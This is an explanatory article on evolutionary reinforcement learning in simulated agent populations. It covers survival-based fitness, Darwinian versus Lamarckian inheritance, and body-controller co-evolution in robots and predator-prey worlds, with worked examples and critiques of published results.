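# Combining evolution and reinforcement learning in agent populations: survival time as fitness and its pitfalls

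## Two ways agents adapt: selection and learning

An agent in a computer simulation is a program that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a simulated robot or a simulated animal looking for food. The rule that maps what the agent senses to what it does is its policy. In most current work, the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A programmer can write a policy by hand or let the agents improve through selection or learning, two processes that also occur in nature. Selection changes a population from one generation to the next because some members leave more offspring than others, while learning changes a single agent's behaviour during its lifetime. Researchers have built simulations that run both at once since at least 1991.

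### Selection

Darwin illustrated natural selection with wolves. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they raise more cubs, which also have long legs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives the biologist Richard Lewontin's summary of the process as three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in these respects. Philosophers have found odd cases in which a population meets all three conditions without changing, but the list has held up well as a practical guide.

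An evolutionary algorithm is a computer procedure modeled on natural selection. The program keeps a population of candidate solutions, tests each one, and picks parents from among the better ones. It then makes offspring by copying the parents with small changes. Mutation alters a copy at random, and crossover combines pieces of two parents. The cycle then repeats. A candidate's fitness score is the number the experimenter computes for it in order to choose parents.

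Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette (1999), in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning*, give an example small enough to check by hand. An agent starts in the top left corner of a grid of five by five cells and can move only right or down. Each cell carries a number between −5 and 4, which the agent collects on arrival, and the game ends when it steps off the grid. A policy here is just a list of 25 instructions, "right" or "down", one for each cell. Five sample policies score 8, 9, 17, 11 and 16, and 17 happens to be the best score possible. The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to the score. The five scores add up to 61, so the best policy has a 28% chance at each draw and the worst has 13%; in a new generation of five, the best can expect about 1.4 copies and the worst about 0.7. (Real populations are larger, usually 100 to 1,000 policies.)

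This procedure scores whole policies rather than single moves. A policy with a bad instruction on its route gets a lower total and leaves fewer copies, so the bad instruction becomes rarer along with the rest of that policy's instructions.

### Learning

Reinforcement learning works on one agent, move by move. The agent receives an observation and uses its policy to pick an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a numerical reward. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the agent's expected total reward, usually giving less weight to rewards further in the future.

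Moriarty and colleagues solve the same grid this way too, with a method called Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with one entry for every pair of cell and move. Each entry estimates how much reward is still to come if the agent makes that move and plays as well as possible afterwards. After every move the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

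Here $s$ is the cell, $a$ the move, $r$ the reward, $s'$ the next cell, and $\alpha$ a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose the table holds 10 for moving right from the cell in the second row and second column, the reward is 1, and the best entry for the next cell is 14. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the entry rises to 12.5, and it moves towards its true value of 15 with further visits. The entry for moving down settles at only 8 because the cell below holds the −5, so an agent that chooses the move with the larger entry goes right.

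A reinforcement learner finds out which move was the mistake, whereas selection uses only one fitness total per life. In *Bridging Evolutionary Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2024) identify this neglect of individual states, actions and rewards as a major reason why evolutionary algorithms need so many trials. However, reinforcement learning explores poorly, can settle on a mediocre policy, and gives results that depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate. A population that varies at random is better at escaping mediocre policies. It can also vary traits that a learner can't adjust in itself, such as body shape.

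### One process inside the other

Most combinations nest learning inside evolution. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) describes a general scheme in which an outer loop of evolution surrounds an inner loop where each agent interacts with its environment. An agent is born with inherited traits, which pass from parent to offspring with possible mutation. These can include its speed, its body shape, the starting weights of its network, and even the weights that determine what it finds rewarding. The agent then learns during its lifetime, and what it learns affects how well it does and therefore whether it reproduces. Its offspring repeat the cycle with slightly different traits.

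Systems differ in how they divide the work between evolution and learning. In *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025), evolution alters the layout of the agents' neural networks between generations, and reinforcement learning tunes the connection weights within each generation. In the 1991 system, each agent has an inherited network that evaluates its situation and stays fixed for life, and a second network that learns from those evaluations how to act. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) have rebuilt this system with open code in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. However the work is divided, running learning inside evolution takes a lot of computation, because every agent in every generation needs a lifetime of training. With 100 agents per generation, 400 generations require 40,000 lifetimes.

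A designer also has to decide whether offspring inherit what their parent learned. Under Darwinian inheritance they receive only what the parent was born with, while under Lamarckian inheritance they also receive what it learned. If training changes a robot's weights, its Darwinian child gets a mutated copy of the initial weights and its Lamarckian child gets a copy of the trained ones. Bai and colleagues call the Darwinian methods inefficient because each generation discards what the previous one learned. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, prove a version of this in a mathematical model of a population whose environment has changed. When inherited behaviour is fixed for life, adaptation can take arbitrarily long if individuals with the best behaviour are rare at the outset. When individuals can learn and pass on the improvement, the time no longer depends on how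 rare those individuals were. Learning still matters under Darwinian inheritance because it influences who survives to reproduce, and through this selection, behaviour that was first learned can later become innate (the Baldwin effect).

Many of the difficulties in this field come from confusing reward with fitness. Reward is the signal that an agent's learning algorithm is designed to increase during the agent's life. A fitness score is a number the experimenter uses to choose parents. Reproductive fitness is the expected contribution of a type of agent to later generations, and it exists whether or not anyone computes it. In a world where agents just live, breed and die, there may be no fitness score. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) write in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* that the fitness function in such worlds is "not defined anywhere but simply emerges" from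 survival and reproduction.

That definition uses expected offspring because the actual number depends partly on luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* compares fitness to fragility, since a well-adapted organism can have bad luck and die without offspring, just as a fragile glass can go unbroken. The number of offspring one individual leaves is therefore a noisy measure of its fitness. The average number of offspring can also mislead. A type that leaves two offspring in every generation has the same average as a type that alternates between one and three, but after two generations the first has four descendants and the second has three.

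### A world of predators and prey

*Evolution of a Complex Predator-Prey Ecosystem* (Yamada, Shawe-Taylor and Fountas, 2020) describes a grid world that combines selection and learning in a few rules. The grid measures 600 by 600 cells and wraps around, so an agent leaving by one edge comes back at the opposite one. Training starts with 1,000 predators and 1,000 prey. Yamada and colleagues built three versions. In the one with inherited bodies, predators and prey differ as follows.

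| | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited traits | speed, attack strength | speed, resilience (resistance to attack) |
| Reward | +1 for a catch, otherwise 0 | −1 on capture, otherwise 0 |
| Cause of death | hunger | predators |
| Births per living agent per time step | 0.003 | 0.006 |

With 1,000 prey alive, six new ones appear at each time step. For each new prey, the program picks two parents at random and blends their traits. If the parents have values $p_A$ and $p_B$ for a trait, the child gets $r p_A + (1-r) p_B$, where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. For example, parents with resilience 4 and 6 and an $r$ of 0.25 produce a child with resilience 5.5. Occasionally, a mutation adds a random positive or negative amount. A blend always falls between the parents' values, so only mutation can move a trait beyond the range already present in the population.

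The newborn sees a square patch of the grid around it as coloured pixels, along with information on health, attack, resilience and speed. At each step it moves right, left, forward or backward. There are far too many possible views for a table of values, so a neural network with a memory of recent steps estimates the value of each move. An update of the kind shown above trains the network. The prey gets no reward for eating or having young, only the −1 at the end. The algorithm discounts the future by 1% per step, so a capture ten steps away counts as −0.90 and one a hundred steps away as −0.37. The prey can therefore learn only to postpone capture.

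Training such a network requires unbroken stretches of experience, and a death partway through would leave a gap. Yamada and colleagues avoid this by copying the world and running the copy for a fixed number of steps. Agents that die in the copy stay in place and receive their penalty. The program then updates the networks, discards the copy and returns to the original world, where death is permanent.

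A predator can attack prey inside the five-by-five square of cells around it. Each attack has a strength of 3, so the first reduces the prey's resilience from 5.5 to 2.5 and the second kills it. The predator then receives a reward of +1, shared if several predators made the kill together, and regains some of the health it loses with every move. A predator that goes too long without a catch starves.

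Yamada and colleagues describe survival time as the fitness function, although the program never scores the agents. It selects parents from the living prey without regard to their qualities, so a longer life helps only by giving an agent more chances to reproduce. This is the simplest form of survival-based fitness. With six births per step and two parents per birth, each of the 1,000 living prey has about a 1.2% chance per step of becoming a parent. A prey that survives 100 steps can expect 1.2 offspring, and one that survives 200 can expect 2.4.

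After 200,000 steps, average attack strength had risen to about 5 and average resilience to about 5.5. In a comparison run where the agents moved at random, both reached only about 3.5. Yamada and colleagues conclude that learning enhances the evolution of bodies, and suggest that trained agents meet each other more often, which would strengthen selection. They may be right, but the results come from test runs with policies trained beforehand. These runs compare skilled behaviour with random behaviour, rather than agents that learn from birth with agents that cannot learn. The paper also does not describe any inheritance of learned weights, so it leaves open whether behaviour is inherited in a Darwinian or Lamarckian way. The question does not arise for the physical traits, because learning does not change them.

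### Why people build such systems, and what goes wrong

One practical reason to use evolution is that a robot's body and controller have to suit each other, so an engineer who designs the body by hand limits what the controller can do. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) credits early work in the field with showing that evolution can produce both, as an alternative to manual design.

Biologists instead use these worlds to rerun evolution under conditions they control. *Exploring the coevolution of predator and prey morphology and behavior* (2016) evolves the behaviour and eyesight of simulated predators and prey together, and lets the experimenter vary the confusion that predators suffer when they face many prey at once. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) studies rewards, looking at how fear of predators might evolve. Learning alone changes such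 ecosystems. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), predators that learn tend to stabilise the two populations, while prey that learn often cause oscillations and sometimes a collapse.

The most ambitious hope is that adaptation will continue without an end point. When competitors also adapt, each improvement on one side makes the task harder for the other, so no designer has to invent the next challenge. Abrantes and colleagues see this as a path to human-like intelligence, since evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence. Strannegård and co-workers similarly argue that modelling animals, with evolution and learning running side by side, is a natural route to the same goal.

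These systems fail in ways that are hard to spot from a rising performance curve. Survival time can be a poor guide to reproductive fitness, since an agent can live long by avoiding everything, including mates. Learning can bring agents with good and bad inherited traits to the same level of performance, which makes it hard for selection to favour the good traits (the hiding effect). A reward that once led agents towards survival and reproduction can stop doing so as other agents evolve. In a small population, a trait can spread by chance alone (genetic drift). Selection can also discard what Bai and colleagues call "late bloomers", and a population that loses its variety too soon converges on a mediocre design. Where predators and prey both evolve, a higher catch rate may mean better predators or merely worse prey, so *A Framework for Learning Predator-prey Agents from Simulation to Real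 World* (2020) tested the best of each generation against opponents from all the others. A population can also die out, a possibility that Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) found missing from much of the earlier work on evolution and learning. If the run stops before that happens, the experimenter knows only that the population would have lasted at least that long.

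## Deciding what is inherited and what is learned

The designer of such a system must decide what an agent inherits and what it has to learn. The usual candidates for inheritance are the body, the policy's starting weights, the learning algorithm's settings, the reward function, and the weights a parent learned during its lifetime. Many systems pass on several of these.

The body should be inherited because a learning algorithm cannot change physical traits such as leg length. But a new body usually needs a new way of moving, and selection may discard a good body because its controller is still poor. *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments* (de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen, 2026) gives this mismatch as the reason for letting each newborn robot practise before the program scores it.

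An agent that inherits its starting weights doesn't have to begin life behaving randomly. This matters most in a world where it can starve or run into a predator before it has learned anything. Inherited weights also make the Baldwin effect possible, because learned behaviour can become innate only if agents are born with a policy that can encode it. The drawback is that there are many weights and mutation changes them blindly. Even the small controllers in de Bruin and colleagues' robots have 321.

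The learning algorithm's settings are only a few numbers, but results depend heavily on them. In their 2024 survey, Li and colleagues treat using evolution to tune these settings as a separate branch of research.

When agents inherit their reward function, the designer has less to guess. Without a fitness score, it may be unclear what an agent should try to achieve from moment to moment, but agents whose reward happens to lead them to food will leave more offspring than other agents. A goal can also stay useful for longer than any particular behaviour. If the food moves, an agent rewarded for eating can learn a new route, while an agent born with the old route goes hungry. But an agent with a bad reward will learn bad behaviour, and will learn it faster with a better learning algorithm.

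Passing on learned weights can save a lot of training, but how well it works depends on how closely the child's body and surroundings resemble the parent's.

### Inherited goals: the 1991 system

David Ackley and Michael Littman let their agents inherit a reward and a set of starting weights. The agents live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to shelter in and walls. Mitchell and Forrest (1993) describe the system in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*. Each agent has two neural networks. The evaluation network takes in what the agent sees and the state of its body, including its energy level, and outputs one number for how good the situation is. Its weights come from the agent's genome and never change. The action network picks a move to one of the four neighbouring cells. Its starting weights also come from the genome, but learning changes them.

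At every time step the program does four things for each agent:

1. It runs the evaluation network on the current situation.
2. It subtracts the evaluation from the step before. If $E_t$ is the evaluation at time $t$, the reward is $r_t = E_t - E_{t-1}$.
3. If the reward is positive, it adjusts the action network so that the last move becomes more likely in the situation where the agent made it. If the reward is negative, it makes that move less likely.
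4. It runs the adjusted action network to choose the next move.

Suppose an agent inherits weights that give a high evaluation when a plant is close. It happens to step north towards a plant, and its evaluation rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The reward is the difference, +0.2, so the agent becomes more likely to step north when it sees a plant in that direction. Over its life it learns to walk to food, although nobody programmed it to. Even eating brings no reward unless the inherited network's evaluation is higher after the meal than before.

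Ackley and Littman's *Generalization and Scaling in Reinforcement Learning* describes the kind of update used in the third step. The action network's output is partly random, so the program can run the network again after an update and check the result. After a success, the program keeps updating until the network produces the successful output again. After a failure, it keeps updating until the network produces a different one. Ackley and Littman found it important to use a smaller learning rate for punishment than for reward. This makes sense because a reward points to one good move, while a punishment only rules out one of four.

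An agent dies if its energy runs too low or a carnivore kills it. Once it has stored enough energy, it can reproduce by copying its genome with mutations, and two agents near each other can also combine their genomes. Selection happens through these deaths and births, without an explicit fitness score. Offspring don't inherit what a parent's action network has learned, so inheritance is Darwinian. A bad evaluation network can disappear only through selection. For example, an agent whose evaluation network rates carnivores as good will learn to approach them and will probably die young.

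Ackley and Littman compared five kinds of population, whose agents either learned and evolved, only learned, only evolved, kept fixed random weights, or moved at random. They measured roughly the average time until the whole population died out, not how long individual agents lived. Populations that learned and evolved lasted longest, followed closely by those that only learned. Those that only evolved died out far sooner.

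A likely reason is that evolution needs many generations to assemble a working action network by mutation, and a population can die out first. A learner benefits within its own lifetime from any evaluation network that happens to be right. The small gap between learning alone and learning combined with evolution could be due to chance. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo point out that the original paper reports no variances, confidence intervals or significance tests, which is partly why they rebuilt the system.

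The roles of the two inherited networks also shifted during a run. In early generations, the genes that made agents rate nearby food as good varied little across the population, while the starting weights for approaching food varied more. Later this reversed. By then agents were born with a tendency to approach food, so a fault in the goal did them less harm. Ackley and Littman took this as a form of the Baldwin effect, though Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had determined how strong it was.

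### Later methods with the same name

Ackley and Littman called their approach Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning. The same name now covers a different family of methods, including the one in *Evolution-Guided Policy Gradient in Reinforcement Learning* (Khadka and Tumer, 2018), which searches for one good policy for a fixed robot body. The policies do not share a world, compete for food or breed when they have enough energy. The designer supplies the reward, and a policy's fitness is its total reward over an episode.

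The system has a population of ten policies and an eleventh policy that learns by gradient descent, in which an algorithm calculates how to adjust each weight to raise the expected reward. In each generation, the ten policies take turns controlling the robot. The best pass to the next generation unchanged, and mutated and recombined copies of other good policies fill the remaining places.

The program stores every step that any policy takes in a shared memory, which holds up to a million records of a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation. The learner trains on random batches of 128 records, so it learns from the experience of ten other policies as well as its own. Every one to ten generations, depending on the task, the program copies the learner's weights over the weakest member of the population. Selection then spreads the copy if it does well and removes it if it does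 badly. Khadka and Tumer call this a Lamarckian mechanism because the population inherits what the learner picked up from individual experiences.

Khadka and Tumer tested evolution, reinforcement learning and a combination of the two on a double pendulum, where the controller has to keep two linked poles upright. With a reward at every step, reinforcement learning alone and the combination both solved the task in under 3,000 episodes, while evolution alone took about 22,000. When they withheld all reward until the end of the episode, reinforcement learning alone failed. Evolution still took about 22,000 episodes, since it uses only the total reward for the episode, and the combination took fewer than 10,000.

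The combination beat its learning algorithm alone on all six simulated robots, and it beat evolution alone on five and tied it on the sixth. The comparison was fair in terms of experience because Khadka and Tumer counted the steps taken by all the policies in the population.

Khadka and Tumer also ran the combination without selection on two of the tasks, a running half-cheetah and a swimmer, and performance fell by about 80% on both. The population evidently had to favour policies that did well, as well as supply varied experience, though two tasks are a small sample. The drop is unsurprising on the swimmer, where evolution alone had matched the combination and selection discarded the copied learner 76% of the time. On the half-cheetah, the copied learner ranked among the best 84% of the time, yet removing selection did just as much damage. Their explanation is that leaning forward makes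 the cheetah faster, so the gradient keeps pushing it to lean further until it falls over. The learner often fails to recover from this, but a population still contains policies that lean less.

Learning also helped evolution. Two of the robots receive a small constant reward for every step they stay upright. Evolution alone produced policies that balanced on the spot and collected this reward until time ran out. Evolution combined with learning did the same at first, but the learner's exploration and gradient updates eventually got the robots moving.

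A shared memory works here because all the policies control the same body and receive the same reward. These results therefore do not carry over directly to worlds like Ackley and Littman's, where each agent learns from its own life and agents may differ in what they find rewarding.

The computation needed to test so many policies remains a problem for all these methods. In *Surrogate-Assisted Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning Based on Autoencoder and Hyperbolic Neural Network*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train a second model to predict which new policies are promising, so that only those have to run in the simulator. Their method beat earlier approaches on ten Atari games and four simulated robots. Researchers now use the term "evolutionary reinforcement learning" loosely enough to include this method, which evolves policies without any reinforcement learning.

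When bodies evolve too, research in 2026 still trains a separate controller for each body, which takes a lot of compute. *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* (2026) evolves the bodies with a standard genetic algorithm and trains the controllers with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. It describes training each controller separately as the most reliable option.

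### Passing on what the parent learned

Ackley and Littman tested Lamarckian inheritance in a separate experiment, which Kevin Kelly recounts in the chapter *Artificial Evolution* of *Out of Control*. They ran about a million individuals on a computer with 16,000 processors. Each individual had a genome and a working copy of it that changed as the individual tried to solve a problem during its life. When parents passed on the improved copy instead of the original genome, the population found solutions almost twice as good.

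This was easy to arrange because the working copy had the same format as the genome. A blacksmith's children do not inherit big biceps. Kelly explains that such inheritance would be very hard for an animal because its body would have to work out which genetic changes would produce the bigger muscle.

Passing learned weights to offspring is harder when robots' bodies also evolve, because a child may lack the joint that a weight belongs to. *Lamarck's Revenge* (Luo, Miras and colleagues, 2023) works around this by storing weights according to hinge position. Its simulated robots consist of up to ten modules, with bricks and motorised hinges attached to a core. Each hinge has an oscillator that swings it back and forth, and learning tunes the oscillators and the connections between neighbouring ones. The genome has room for 14 weights at each of the 440 positions where a hinge could sit. After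 learning, the program writes each weight back into the slot for its position. A child with a hinge in the same place uses the weight, and a child without one carries it unused and can pass it on.

The robots had to reach two target points in 40 simulated seconds. Each population held 50 robots and produced 25 new ones per generation for 30 generations. Every robot had 280 trials to improve its controller, for a total of 217,000 learning trials per run. Luo and colleagues ran the Lamarckian and Darwinian versions 20 times each, and the robots learned in both.

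The Lamarckian populations ended with an average fitness about 25% higher than the Darwinian populations. They reached the Darwinian populations' final level around generation 14, in about half the time. Their newborns also performed better before any learning, which Luo and colleagues attribute to a closer match between the inherited controller and the body.

The learning method in this experiment tried out complete sets of weights, scored each set as a whole and recombined the better ones, which is not reinforcement learning. Bodies became alike faster in the Lamarckian populations. Luo and colleagues interpret this as faster convergence on superior designs, but a population that had converged too early would show the same decline in variety.

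### When the child differs from its parent

In both versions of the experiment, children whose bodies differed more from their fitter parent's tended to have lower fitness. This may be largely because big changes to a body are often harmful whatever the controller. But the relation was stronger in the Lamarckian populations, which suggests that a learned controller depends more on the body it was learned in.

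De Bruin and colleagues make controllers easier to pass on by building them from identical parts. Their soft robots consist of 5 to 25 square blocks, and each block runs a copy of the same small network. The inherited weights therefore fit a body of any shape, though they may still perform badly in it.

One set of robots in this study used reinforcement learning, and their children inherited only part of what the parents had learned. The learning algorithm relies on a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward from the state of the whole body. Because the critic's structure depends on the body, each child inherits a trained policy but starts with a random critic. Until the critic improves, it could push a good policy in the wrong direction. The damage is limited because a robot's fitness is the score of its best episode out of 50.

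Another set used Bayesian optimisation, which predicts from past trials which weights are worth testing next. Here a child uses the first 8 of its 50 trials to test its parent's best controllers. If none of them suits the new body, it has 42 trials left to look for another controller.

A change in the environment can cause the same trouble as a change in the body. In some older models, Lamarckian inheritance had no benefit in changing environments, but *Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments* (Luo, Miras and colleagues, 2024) reports that it did better than Darwinian inheritance. De Bruin and colleagues found that Lamarckian inheritance did worse only when the changes called for conflicting behaviour and the robots could not tell which behaviour they needed. When the bumps in the ground varied between generations, much the same way of moving worked on all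 of them, so inheriting learned weights helped. When the goal switched between left and right every generation, children inherited skill at going the wrong way, and Darwinian inheritance did better. The Lamarckian advantage returned when the robots had a sensor for the direction of the goal, because one controller could then handle both cases.

A more radical option is to train a single controller for all bodies and pass it down the generations. *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* warns that such a controller favours the bodies it learned to control first. Novel bodies perform badly with it and lose out, so the population settles on a design too early. According to *Social Learning Strategies for Evolved Virtual Soft Robots* (2026), one way to limit mismatches is to keep an archive of learned controllers and give a new robot only those from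 robots with the same number of sensors and motors. However, De Bruin and colleagues report from related work that, when all the robots in a population have fairly similar bodies, a good teacher is better than one with the most similar body.

Training every body from scratch can miss good controllers. *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential* (2025) takes five bodies whose best known controllers came from evolving body and controller together, and trains new controllers for them from scratch. For two of the five, the estimated chance of beating the best known controller this way was below 1%. Direct training probably got stuck on a mediocre way of moving, which a controller that had evolved along with a changing body avoided. A designer with enough computing power could train each child twice, once from inherited weights and once from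 scratch, and keep the better result.

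## Running selection and learning together: separate trials or one shared world

A program can combine evolution with learning in two ways. It can run a separate trial for each new body, training a controller for that body and scoring the result, and then choose parents by score. Or it can put all the agents into one continuing world, where they are born, learn, breed and die without anyone needing to score them. Robot designers mostly use separate trials, while people who simulate ecosystems mostly use a shared world. The choice determines how long an agent can learn before selection acts on it, and how easily an experimenter can tell why a trait spread.

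### Training each body on its own

Separate trials take a lot of computation because judging a new body usually means training a new controller from scratch, according to *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* (Ha, 2018) avoids this nested training by putting a robot's leg measurements and network weights into a single list of numbers and adjusting them all together. A two-legged walker solved a hard obstacle course in 12 hours this way, compared with 40 hours for a walker with the standard legs. However, the method could only change the length and thickness of existing parts, by up to 75%, and could not add a leg.

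*Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* (Gupta, Savarese and colleagues, 2021) describes Deep Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning, a system that evolves bodies by adding and removing limbs and trains a new controller of about 250,000 weights for each body.

Each body is a tree of parts. The root is a spherical head, and the branches are up to ten cylindrical limbs connected by motorised hinges. The genome describes these parts directly, and every measurement comes from a short list of options. Gupta and colleagues, for example, let a limb be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 metres long and have one of six densities. The short lists stop the program from spending hours of training on two nearly identical bodies, but still allow about $10^{18}$ different bodies.

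A child has one parent and differs from it by a mutation. Mutations can add or delete limbs, change the length or density of existing ones, or alter a joint's axes, range of movement or gearing. They act on left and right limbs together, so every body is symmetrical and has less trouble balancing. If a new limb would collide with another, the program discards the mutation.

A run starts with 576 random bodies. Each gets an untrained network and 5 million steps of practice with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. Its fitness score is its average reward over roughly the last 100,000 of those steps. From then on, the program repeats the following cycle:

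1. It draws four bodies at random from the population.
2. It makes a mutated copy of the one with the highest score.
3. It trains the copy from scratch for 5 million steps and scores it.
4. It adds the copy to the population and removes the oldest body.

Inheritance is therefore Darwinian.

These numbers determine the strength of selection. Each birth removes the oldest body, so a body stays in the population for 576 births. At each birth it has a 4 in 576 chance of entering the tournament, so it enters four tournaments on average. The best body wins every tournament it enters and has about four children. A body in the middle of the ranking beats three random rivals one time in eight, so it has about half a child on average.

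Removing the oldest body rather than the worst prevents a body from staying in the population indefinitely because of one lucky score. Training the same body twice can give quite different scores. With this rule, a body's line survives only if its children, which all train from scratch, also win tournaments.

The cycle also keeps many processors busy. In a conventional generational scheme, every member of the population must finish training before any can breed. *Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots* (2026) notes that replacing a whole generation also worsens the mismatch between bodies and controllers. Gupta and colleagues instead run 288 trials in parallel, and each group of processors starts a new tournament as soon as it finishes a trial. A full run trains about 4,000 bodies over an average of ten generations and takes less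 than 16 hours on 1,152 processors, or about 4.6 processor-hours per body.

### How the environment shaped the bodies

Gupta and colleagues ran the system three times in each of three environments. In the first, the agents had to move forward as fast as possible over flat ground. In the second, they had to cross hills, steps and rubble, which the program rearranged for every attempt. In the third, they had to push a box to a target over the same kind of rough ground.

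In the first two environments, the reward for learning was forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, while the tournaments counted only speed. An attempt ended if the agent's head dropped below half its starting height. Without this rule, almost all the agents would immediately fall over and move like snakes.

Average fitness roughly tripled in the first two environments and doubled in the third. Bodies from all three had similar weights and about 16 independent joint movements, but their shapes differed. On flat ground, many had widely spaced limbs and ran by continually falling forward, with a single limb on the head to catch the fall. Bodies from rough ground were longer and lower, and often had two symmetrical limbs in place of the single head limb. Bodies that had to push a box developed pincer-like arms that reached forward.

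Gupta and colleagues then tested whether harder environments produce bodies that are better at learning in general. They took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained new controllers for them on eight other tasks, such as running back and forth, climbing out of a bowl-shaped valley and pushing a box uphill. The bodies that had evolved to push boxes beat the flat-ground bodies on seven of the eight. When the researchers cut training to a fifth of the original amount, the bodies from both rough-ground environments had a larger advantage.

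The statistical tests treat each environment's results as a sample of 50, but the results come from ten bodies trained five times each. Those ten bodies come from only three evolutionary runs, and some may be close relatives, so the comparison between environments rests on three independent runs per environment.

### Do later bodies learn faster?

Later bodies also needed less training to reach a given level of skill. Gupta and colleagues set a threshold at the score that only a quarter of the initial population had beaten, and traced the ancestors of the 100 best final bodies. Within ten generations, the average training needed to reach the threshold fell by half. In one family that evolved on flat ground, the eighth-generation descendant finished training with twice the founder's score and matched the founder's final score in a fifth of the time.

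They call this a morphological Baldwin effect. Descendants inherit only a body, but that body lets them learn early in life a skill their ancestors had only late in life. The tournaments compared scores at the end of training, so they did not directly reward fast learning. Bodies that used less energy tended to score higher and learn faster, so Gupta and colleagues suggest that selecting for high scores also selected for fast learning. This evidence is correlational, because they did not vary energy use on its own.

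Song, Yang and colleagues offer a different explanation in *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning*. They argue that Gupta and colleagues stopped training too soon, so the scores favoured bodies that learn quickly over bodies that would eventually do better. Gupta and colleagues wrote that the learning curves "largely saturate" within 5 million steps, but Song and colleagues see the same curves still clearly rising at the end.

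Song and colleagues describe a learning curve with two numbers:

$$f(C) = A \tanh\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{C}{C^*}\right)$$

Here $C$ is the amount of training so far, $C^*$ is the amount needed for learning to level off, $A$ is the highest score the body can reach, and $\alpha$ is how fast it gets there. Suppose a fast learner has $A = 6$ and $\alpha = 3$, and a slow one has $A = 10$ and $\alpha = 1.2$. A third of the way through training, the fast learner leads by 4.6 to 3.8. A program that stopped training then would select the fast learner as the parent, even though the slow learner would lead by 8.3 to 6.0 at the end.

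The experiments used simulated soft robots made of blocks, with training lengths from 200 to 3,000 rounds. There were five runs at each length, and each run tried 1,000 bodies. When training was short, the surviving bodies' learning speed $\alpha$ rose over the generations. When it lasted 3,000 rounds, $\alpha$ stayed roughly level. Among 250 of the best bodies, the correlation between final score $A$ and $\alpha$ was only 0.05, so selecting these robots for the best final score would not automatically bring faster learning.

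Part of the disagreement comes from measuring speed differently. By the formula above, the training needed to reach a fixed score $L$ is

$$C = \frac{C^*}{\alpha}\,\operatorname{artanh}\!\left(\frac{L}{A}\right)$$

so it falls when $\alpha$ rises, but also when $A$ rises. Suppose the mark is 3 and a body's best possible score is 4. A descendant with the same $\alpha$ and a best possible score of 8 reaches the mark in 40% of the time. Since average fitness doubled or tripled in Gupta and colleagues' runs, higher final scores could account for much of the halving they found. Their observation that descendants reach the ancestors' level earlier still stands, but it doesn't establish that evolution favoured a higher $\alpha$. The direct test would be to rerun their system with much longer training, which Song and colleagues did not do.

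### Living, learning and dying in one world

Yamada and colleagues' predator-prey simulation draws each newborn's parents at random from the living agents, without trials or tournaments, so agents that live longer have more chances to breed. In Gupta and colleagues' system, each body stays in the population until a fixed number of others have been born. A high score lets it have more children but does not extend its life.

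Anyone who rebuilds Yamada and colleagues' world will run into an error in the birth formula. The paper prints it as

$$N^{\text{new}}_t = \min(1,\; N_t \times p)$$

where $N_t$ is the number of living predators or prey and $p$ is the birth rate, 0.003 for predators and 0.006 for prey. The text then explains that the rule ensures at least one new agent per step, which requires "max" instead of "min". With 1,000 prey, "max" gives six births per step and "min" gives one. Under "min", births would also stay at one per step however large the population grew.

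The corrected rule has the side effect of guaranteeing a rare species one birth per step. Fifty predators would normally produce 0.15 young per step, so the guaranteed birth raises their rate almost sevenfold. This makes extinction unlikely and keeps the experiment running, but the simulation then provides little evidence about how long such populations would last unaided.

### Did learning speed up the evolution of traits?

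Over 200,000 steps, attack strength and resilience rose to about 5 and 5.5 among trained agents, but only to about 3.5 among agents that moved at random. Yamada and colleagues attribute the difference to learning, but several features of the experiment make that doubtful.

Higher trait values have no stated drawback. A predator loses the same amount of health per move whether its attack is weak or strong, and prey give up nothing for greater resilience. Higher values can therefore only help, so they should rise in any population whose predators and prey sometimes meet. They did rise under random movement, because even a predator that moves at random ends up near prey, and a stronger attack then makes a kill more likely. Since the traits can improve without learning, the only open question is whether learning made them improve faster.

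The networks had been trained beforehand, so the runs compare skilled agents with unskilled ones. Agents that inherited the same skills as fixed instincts might have produced the same curves. To isolate the effect of learning, an experimenter would start two populations with identical policies and switch learning off in one.

Skilled and unskilled populations also differ in size. In a version of the world with the same birth rates but no evolving traits, the number of randomly moving prey stayed near zero for long periods, and the populations swung irregularly. With trained agents, the populations cycled steadily, with much lower peaks. If the same happened in the version with traits, the skilled and unskilled populations also differed in their numbers of births and potential parents.

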